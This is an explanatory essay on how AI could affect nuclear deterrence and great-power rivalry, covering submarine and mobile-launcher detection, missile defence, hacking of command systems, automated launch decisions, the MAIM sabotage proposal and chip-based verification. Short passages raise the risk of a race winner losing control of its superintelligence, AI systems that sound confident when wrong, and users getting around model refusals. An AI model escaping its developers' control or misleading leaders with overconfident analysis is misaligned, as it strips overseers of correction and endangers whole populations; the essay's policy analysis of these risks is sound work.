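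Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

All this depends on enough weapons surviving a first attack. Satellites can easily find missiles in fixed silos, so nuclear states keep some of their weapons moving. The United States has missile submarines and bombers as well as silos. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

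To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy these weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight, or stop the order to fire from reaching their crews. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, *Foreign Affairs*, 2025) examines whether AI could make any of the three possible.

### Finding submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mainly listen for submarines, but modern submarines are very quiet. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

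AI could help most with sensor fusion, which means combining weak signals from several instruments. The instruments might include sonar, detectors for the slight disturbance a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites used to find wakes on the surface. If three instruments each wrongly flag one square kilometre of sea in 100, and their errors are unrelated, all three will wrongly flag the same square kilometre only once in a million.

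That is a great improvement, but the oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres, so the system would still raise about 360 false alarms, compared with perhaps ten American missile submarines on patrol. It would also miss real submarines. If each instrument detects a submarine 90 per cent of the time, all three detect it only 73 per cent of the time.

The AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale thinks a state with a large AI lead could still find hidden nuclear forces. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines a dense network of radar satellites, laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones that would follow each submarine from then on.

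The lasers would work only in very clear water. Even in the clearest ocean, blue light loses about 2 per cent of its strength per metre, so a pulse sent 200 metres down returns at about one three-thousandth of its original strength, not counting what the hull absorbs. In murkier water, where light loses 10 per cent per metre, practically nothing comes back. Most underwater drones cannot stay out for long, and they cannot communicate far without revealing their position.

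Countries can also make their submarines harder to find. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy mentioned jamming and decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors and ships protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, which hostile navies can't enter.

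History gives some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realised. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. But the United States was never confident enough in its tracking to attempt a disarming attack.

The United States would lose most if submarines became easy to detect, because it keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does. It therefore has a strong reason to protect its own submarines from the same detection technology.

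### Finding missile trucks

Missile trucks look like a more promising target for AI. China shows its launchers in public parades, which provides good pictures for training a detection program. The Maven system used in Iran already does similar work with conventional targets.

Crews hide missile trucks in tunnels, under bridges or beneath camouflage nets, and move them at night or under cloud. The trucks also keep moving after a satellite has detected them. A missile from the United States takes up to 30 minutes to reach Russia or China. In 30 minutes, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. An attacker would need many nuclear warheads to cover that area.

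Pimpale points to submarine missiles on low trajectories, which could fly 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. This would cut the area a truck could reach before impact to about 140 square kilometres, and an attacker that could correct the missile's aim in flight might need only one warhead. The defender can more than double that area by driving the truck faster, at 60 kilometres an hour. However, the area includes off-road ground, and real trucks mostly keep to roads, which makes their positions easier to predict.

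Other countermeasures are cheap as well. A state can stretch netting over its roads, build decoy trucks, transmit fewer radio signals, or feed false information into channels the attacker watches. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects AI to help with this kind of deception and to act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. A defender therefore doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's, as long as netting still hides its forces from the attacker's AI.

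### Shooting missiles down

A missile defence has to track hundreds of objects flying at about 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the real warheads and hit them within half an hour. AI could help predict the objects' paths and separate warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. But the software would need data on a rival's decoys, and the rival hides that data and could falsify it during its missile tests.

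Cost has been the larger obstacle to missile defence. Winter-Levy says the planned American system could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. An attacker can add missiles and decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. It can also evade interceptors with manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, or bypass them with nuclear torpedoes or a bomb smuggled into a port.

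Even so, rivals have good reason to worry about an imperfect defence. A defence with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each missile has practically no chance of stopping all of a salvo of 300. But if a first strike has left the rival with only five missiles, the same defence has a 59 per cent chance of stopping them all.

### Breaking into command systems

The third route is to stop leaders from ordering retaliation. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a network, and the hardest to assess. Models such as Claude Mythos have already made it easier to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over the warning systems outright but thinks an attacker might be able to confuse or delay them.

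A delay might be enough if the attacker used it to destroy the weapons. Otherwise the victim would repair its communications and fire. States can separate their most important systems from outside networks, keep several independent communication channels, and give crews printed codes that hackers cannot reach. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for a nuclear weapon to destroy. Hackers would also need to stay inside the network for a long time, and if they were discovered, the victim could mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

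Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a counterattack if its leaders had been killed. Accounts differ on how automatic it was.

### The arithmetic of a small and a large force

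If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each launcher, and finding one does not change the chance of finding another, the chance of finding them all is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of launchers. That is 54 per cent for 12 launchers and 0.6 per cent for 100. The table gives the same calculation for other detection rates.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 12 | Chance of finding all 100 | Launchers missed out of 100, on average |
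|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 54% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 89% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The attacker must also destroy the launchers it finds. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, its chance of eliminating all 12 falls from 54 to 29 per cent.

The 95 per cent chances may not be independent, though. A surveillance system might see every launcher on 19 days out of 20 and, because of cloud or jamming, none on the other day. Each launcher would still have a 95 per cent chance of discovery, but the attacker would find all of them on 95 per cent of days, whether there were 12 or 100. A large force gives little protection against a shared weakness, such as a radio code that reveals every truck. A mix of launcher types protects better, because a method that finds trucks will probably not find submarines.

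Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too. An attacker can wait for a clear day if cloud blocks its satellites' view, but if it has mistaken a whole class of decoys for real launchers, it won't find out until the real ones fire.

On any of these assumptions, a small arsenal is at least as exposed as a large one, and usually much more so. States with few weapons also tend to have fewer kinds of launcher, less territory to hide them in and weaker air defences against spy drones. AI therefore threatens the arsenals of North Korea, Pakistan and India sooner than Russia's. Yet even at 54 per cent, an attacker would face nearly an even chance that at least one missile survived. Few leaders would accept that risk unless they thought war was unavoidable.

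### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

Fearon argues that AI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. He doubts that even superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain, could enable either against a state that has deployed its forces well, because it would still need information that it might have no way to get. For example, it could not predict a truck's next hiding place if a commander chose it by tossing a coin in private.

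The attack would also require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work correctly at the same time, with no chance of a realistic rehearsal. The president might receive an AI estimate of a 99 per cent chance of success, but nobody could check whether it was right. As the threat grew, the other side would add decoys, move its weapons or find new ways to deliver them.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion but worry more about speed. They told 80,000 Hours that what matters is whether AI produces a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals would have years of warning if a state filled the sea with sensors, but they might not notice an advantage it gained by getting better at analysing data it already has.

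Fearon's argument is most convincing against a perfect first strike, but a government in a desperate crisis might settle for an imperfect one. Many academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long held the opposite view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If they are right, AI could affect a crisis well before it made a first strike safe.

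### How a large AI lead could change the costs

Pimpale replies that first strikes have been impractical mainly because they cost too much. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender always has to spend more than the attacker. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork for one side, that side might build interceptors and satellites so cheaply that its rival could no longer afford to keep up. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

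The layers of such a system would reinforce one another. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 missiles, and its defences stopped nine-tenths of any that survived, it would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping unharmed. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

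Defenders might respond too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next generation of American submarines, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state could be ready to attack two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead.

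The forecast of a tenfold saving is hard to support with Pimpale's evidence. At two rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made both free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. Pimpale expects further savings on components and production engineering, but the buyer would still have to pay for metal, manufacturing and launches. In his example, a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's price to that of the missile, and the missile's owner could still add cheap decoys.

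Trucks, nets and decoys are also much quicker to build than submarines. Russia and China could probably protect enough of their weapons through the early years of an American lead, provided they noticed it. Pimpale's argument is more worrying for small nuclear states, which have fewer options.

### How fear can raise the risk of war

A government has no reliable way to measure its rival's AI capabilities, so it acts on what it believes about them. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the technology. Leaders who think they are about to lose their deterrent may even consider attacking the rival's AI project.

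The simplest response is to build more weapons. If a rival has a 95 per cent chance of finding each launcher, a state that goes from 12 launchers to 50 cuts the rival's chance of finding them all from 54 to 8 per cent. But the rival sees 38 new launchers that could also be used in an attack, and may build more of its own, which is the security dilemma again. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences that could never have stopped a full Russian attack.

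A frightened state may also decide to launch on warning, firing its missiles when its sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. This protects the missiles but makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. If AI makes leaders afraid of losing their weapons within ten minutes, the next officer in Petrov's position will have less time to judge whether a warning is real.

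The third response is to let people lower in the chain of command, or machines, decide when to fire. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect some states might give truck crews more authority to launch, so that the crews need fewer radio messages that an enemy could intercept. They are particularly concerned about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

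A state might even automate its nuclear launch decisions to strengthen its bargaining position. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, suggest that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. An opponent may doubt that a leader would order a suicidal attack, but it can't count on fear to prevent an automated one. The absence of human hesitation would also make a mistaken launch hard to stop.

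### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. The table summarises their positions, as collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons (reaffirmed May 2026) |
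| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use (August 2022, with the United States) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024, with the United States) |
| Russia | Human judgement plays the decisive role, under strict oversight by the highest leaders (2026) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) |
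| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. The American, British and French promises also cover the information that leaders receive, while the joint statement with China covers only the decision itself. A government could honour that statement and still have AI detect an attack, assess it and draw up the options.

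Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. A president with five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would technically be in control. Kimball proposes automatic barriers in command systems to stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use, along with regular reports and independent audits. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give their leaders more time to think.

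The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or a way to check one another's systems. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. In September, the United States and China did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

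Two months later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is known from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of the meeting. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear states, which had boycotted the conference, to keep their weapons under human control, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

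## A race to superintelligence and the threat to stop it by force

A government that worries about its nuclear deterrent can build more missiles or hide them better. If it expects a rival to build superintelligence, it may decide that such measures will soon be useless and that it has to stop the rival's project by force. Some strategists think the threat of such an attack could keep the peace, while others think it could start a war over a danger that may never materialise.

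### How a short lead could become a large one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lasting lead over all rivals. He thought the first project to gain one might suppress its rivals and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker that nobody can challenge.

The current American lead of several months gives nothing like that power. The argument depends on AI taking over AI research, so that better models produce still better ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive. In those months the leader might go from models about as good as people to much better ones, use them to design new weapons, and disarm its rivals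 before they caught up.

The value of a lead depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower (2^0.5). If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable (2^6).

If two economies follow the same growth path and one is a fixed time ahead, the leader stays larger by the same factor when the growth rate is constant, but by a rising factor when growth keeps accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy example of accelerating growth in which the leader is one unit of time ahead. Its economy is 20 times larger than the other at one point and about 150 times larger one unit later.

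They also estimated that in early 2025 developers were increasing the computing power used for training about 4.5-fold a year, while better methods used that power more efficiently. Together these gains were equivalent to multiplying computing power by more than 30 a year, or doubling it about every 2.4 months. A six-month lead was therefore already equivalent to having 5.5 times the computing power, yet no state dominated another because of it. Even 64 times the inputs to AI would not give a state 64 times the military power.

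### What could keep the lead small

AI systems doing research would need chips to test their ideas, and a million of them would share the same data centres. Parrack estimates that even a large lead in chips gives a much smaller lead in research speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that better algorithms alone could raise AI's research capacity ten billion-fold in the decade after it matches human researchers. But algorithms have improved this quickly while developers were also getting more chips for experiments each year, and nobody knows whether progress would continue at nearly that pace if the supply of chips stopped growing.

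Laboratories and equipment also limit how fast technology can advance. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a tenfold speedup in technology at first requires about 21 times as much research effort if only thinking matters, and about 80 times as much if physical inputs make up 30 per cent of research and do not grow. They expect AI to supply far more than that. But their formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If a new missile needs two years of flight tests, a thousand times as many designers may not shorten the tests much.

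A state also has to manufacture what its AI designs. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for drone swarms would require new factories, and then thousands of decisions about how the armed forces should use the drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that high-tech factories take one to three years to build. In one of their examples, automated factories that build more factories double in number every two and a half years. At that pace, a six-month lead gives a state little advantage, as the table shows.

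| What grows | Doubling time | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated factories, in the example | 2.5 years | 1.15 times | 1.02 times |
| Capability that doubles yearly | 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| Training inputs, on the early 2025 trend | 2.4 months | 5.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Capability that doubles monthly | 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

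The last column also shows how espionage could narrow the gap. If capability doubled every month, a rival that stole a month-old copy of the leader's model would cut the leader's advantage from a factor of 64 to a factor of two. The rival would still need chips to run the copy, and China has far fewer than the United States. Better security could stop the theft, but the rival would also know less about what the leader was building.

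These limits make it unlikely that a lead of a few months would let one state disarm a nuclear-armed rival, but the rival might still act because it fears being disarmed.

### Why a shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should prefer a deal that gives each about what it would expect to gain by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail to reach one. The first is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has reason to bluff. The second is that both sides can see a good deal but cannot trust each other to keep it.

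Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 today and 5 over the whole future. Each side loses 0.1 if they go to war, and the winner gets everything. One state has a 0.5 probability of winning today, but only 0.2 once its rival has superintelligence.

- If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × (1 + 5) − 0.1 = 2.9.
- If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it today is 1. Later the rival needs to offer only what the weaker state could gain by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.9. The total is 1.9.

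The declining state therefore attacks, even though an even split would give each side 3, more than either can expect from a war. The rival could promise an even split, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

Not every shift in power leads to war. In this example, the declining state does at least as well by waiting if its later chance of winning is 0.4 or more. The same is true if it sees at most a one-in-three chance that its rival will get superintelligence and expects to stay equally strong otherwise.

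The declining state would rather accept its decline than fight if a war, now or later, would do each side more than 2 in damage, a third of everything at stake. A nuclear war would probably do more damage than that, which is a good reason to doubt that either superpower would openly attack the other's AI industry, though sabotage would do each side much less damage.

Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism can cause fights over anything that affects future bargaining power. Taiwan's chip factories are an example. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

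### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

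Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state is in danger when a rival is close to superintelligence, because the rival may either lose control of its AI, which could harm everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate to everyone else. They conclude that the threatened state will try to disable the project, and that a state that expects this has little reason to start one. They describe a series of increasingly severe actions the threatened state could take.

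1. Spies read developers' messages and break into their devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites with missiles or other weapons.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

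A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one respect more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage can stop the danger, while retaliation doesn't save the cities already lost. A frightened state therefore has a strong reason to carry out the sabotage. But it has to act first, against a country that hasn't attacked anyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this situation, whether or not they adopt it as a policy. Even if states would try to sabotage a threatening project, the threat of sabotage might not keep the peace. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, compared the proposal with established conditions for successful deterrence and concluded that it doesn't yet meet them.

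### Detecting a project in time

A state can deter a project only if it can find out about it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, because one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Satellite images can also reveal large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

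Inspections would be difficult too. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors checking one would also learn a country's economic and military secrets.

Faster research makes detection even harder. If AI made research ten times faster, a spy's report that took three months to arrive would miss as much progress as used to take two and a half years.

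Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, since a country that showed it was running only ordinary services would be safer from attack. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine a site's code and report only whether the site was building a dangerous new model. They call this idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspector and the people who wrote its software.

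### Stopping the project

The second condition is the ability to do enough damage. Above-ground data centres currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so the victim might not realise that somebody had interfered.

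That secrecy helps a saboteur but weakens deterrence. A company that blames faulty chips for a failed training run doesn't learn that its rival is willing to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so a state would eventually have to admit to an attack or announce its intentions.

Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI project. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places, and destroying a data centre doesn't destroy its researchers' knowledge. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enrichment. Sabotage may therefore only delay a project, and the saboteur would have to keep repeating it against better defences.

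Karl Mueller lists ways a government can make attacks on its AI developers less likely to succeed, such as hiding sites, duplicating them or placing spare capacity in allied countries. These measures are expensive and may alarm the other side, and an attacker can still target whatever remains weak. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

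The United States has much more computing power than China, housed in more large sites, so China would have more to destroy. But the United States would lose more from a general campaign of sabotage.

### Deciding what would trigger an attack

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear event to respond to, whereas AI progress has no such moment. Hendrycks and colleagues treat fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, as the great danger, and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people. But AI's share of the work may rise gradually from half to nine-tenths to nearly all, and outsiders would struggle to tell when human decisions had stopped mattering.

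If a state sets its threshold for using force too low, it threatens ordinary commercial research and nobody believes it. With too high a threshold, it may act only after its rival is too far ahead to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. That may be a good prediction, but a developer cannot deliberately stay below a limit that another government has not disclosed.

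Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that countries first agree on safety and security standards. A coalition would threaten force only against a country whose violations created an imminent danger. This would give developers a rule they could follow, though the United States and China would have to agree on it.

### Keeping the conflict small

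An attack mild enough to avoid retaliation might delay a project by only a few weeks. One that stopped it for years would probably destroy facilities worth tens of billions of dollars and might kill people, so the victim would be more likely to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want each government to explain in advance how it would respond at each step. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and developing better cyberweapons so that states need not use missiles.

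Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. But if a government could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, it might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

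Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back even though China had no nuclear weapons yet, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This suggests that even a much stronger state may prefer living with a new danger to starting a war.

China may also have little wish to attack. Mueller thinks its leaders might be content to let Americans reach advanced AI first, then copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, they would want to spy on American companies but would gain nothing by disabling them.

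Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. This supports the claim that a desperate state would attempt sabotage, but it doesn't answer the objections about timing, thresholds and retaliation. Those conditions determine whether the threat prevents or causes a conflict.

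### The risks of racing, and whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. A country that starts one may lose it, and the race may lead to war. The winner may also lose control of the system it has built, because racing leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation on that research harder.

Competition can also make governments accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control of AI, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

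The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 41 per cent.

Aschenbrenner used the same danger as an argument for racing. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to make its AI safe. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on China standing by while the United States gains its advantage, and on Washington then using its lead for safety. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. The bargaining example also suggests that a state that had already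 won would have little reason to keep its promise of non-interference.

It is uncertain whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it is not obviously doing so, at least in public. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has loosened its limits on chip sales. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that American companies and officials had created most of the talk of a race. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI.

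Some evidence points the other way. According to Amadori and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive has said the company's primary objective is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human tasks. The limits Beijing has considered placing on its best models, and its draft export controls of October 2026, look more like the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues found missing. A secret military programme would leave few public traces. China's restraint may also reflect its shortage of chips more than its intentions, in which case a larger supply could change its behaviour.

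Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share its safety research even if China offers nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want anyone to fire a Soviet missile by mistake. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. But some safety methods might also make AI more useful to its owner, and a government would be more reluctant to share those.

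### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use superintelligence to threaten their survival. A public promise is a start, but a state that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation, and its leaders and their aims change over time.

Costly gestures may not prove a state's good intentions. Suppose the United States spent $50 billion on shared medical research. Rivals would learn little from the spending, because an aggressive government would be at least as willing to pay. Avoiding an attack now would let it dominate everyone later. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only if it keeps its word. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and get them back only if it behaved well. But the assets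 would have to be worth more than world domination to deter an aggressive government.

They also suggest training American models to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that the models would refuse to help conquer anyone. Users can still get around such refusals, and a rival couldn't easily check whether the US government had another model that lacked them. Even a model that refused to plan an attack might contribute to ordinary research that later produced a new weapon.

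Partial reassurance can still be useful. In the bargaining example, a state that sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival gaining superintelligence prefers to attack, but at 30 per cent it prefers to wait. If diplomacy, shared benefits and visible limits on military AI lower its estimate from 40 to 30 per cent, they prevent the war. Patell and Guest make the same point without numbers, arguing that a rival needs less reassurance if it doubts that an advantage is possible or would last.

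### Chips that prove how they are used

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building verification into AI chips. A second processor would sit beside each chip and record what the chip did. A sealed enclosure would protect both from tampering. If anyone opened it, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports, and could also disable the chip permanently.

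A country could then prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing the exact amount or its methods. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking any very large training run until several governments had approved it. Alternatively, a rival could run the leader's model on sealed chips that neither side could interfere with, which would share the model's benefits without giving away the model.

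Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a way around the system, which would be very difficult because China already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc make its own security processor and that every device contain both. The device would work only if the two processors agreed, so a backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had the same one. International inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. Inspecting one device in a thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were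 1,000, and a 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000.

Checking a sample of chips works well against large-scale cheating, such as secretly training a frontier model on thousands of altered chips. But stealing a model from the system might require only one compromised device, and the same sample would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including that device. Chip checks could also become less useful, because better algorithms may eventually let people build dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

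Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop. Any agreement would also have to account for the AI chips already in use, which lack these processors and could be used to train a model without anyone's approval.

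## How middle powers try to secure access to AI

Most governments want to keep using the models that American and Chinese companies build without accepting whatever terms those companies and their governments set. They are not building superintelligence themselves or planning to sabotage anyone who does. Middle powers such as Britain, Japan, India and South Korea can influence the terms of access because they have money, skilled people and sometimes a product that the AI industry needs.

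The June 2026 order, which cut foreigners off from two American models overnight, made access to AI an urgent problem for middle powers. Their governments have since considered five main strategies: building national models, sharing the cost of larger projects, holding a chokepoint in the supply chain, adopting AI quickly, and securing access by agreement.

### The Carnegie Endowment's four scenarios

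A middle power's best strategy depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) identifies two variables: the speed of progress at the frontier, and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

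In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. American developers learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, while chip controls hold China back. Models appear with military and hacking skills far beyond those of Claude Mythos, and Washington is both able and motivated to restrict them. Allied governments may get some access, but the public gets little. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to find a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

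The first row of the table follows their account. The other rows set out what the same two variables imply.

| Scenario | Progress and gap | Likely to gain | Likely to lose | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast, large | The United States and suppliers it can't replace | Countries with nothing it needs | Acquire leverage in the supply chain |
| Tiered Access | Slow, large | Close allies of the leading state | Countries it distrusts | Negotiate lasting access |
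| Transform or Die | Fast, small | Countries that reorganise quickly | Countries with slow institutions | Adopt AI and strengthen defences at once |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow, small | Countries with many engineers who can apply AI | Governments that spent heavily on copying frontier models | Invest in skills and adoption |

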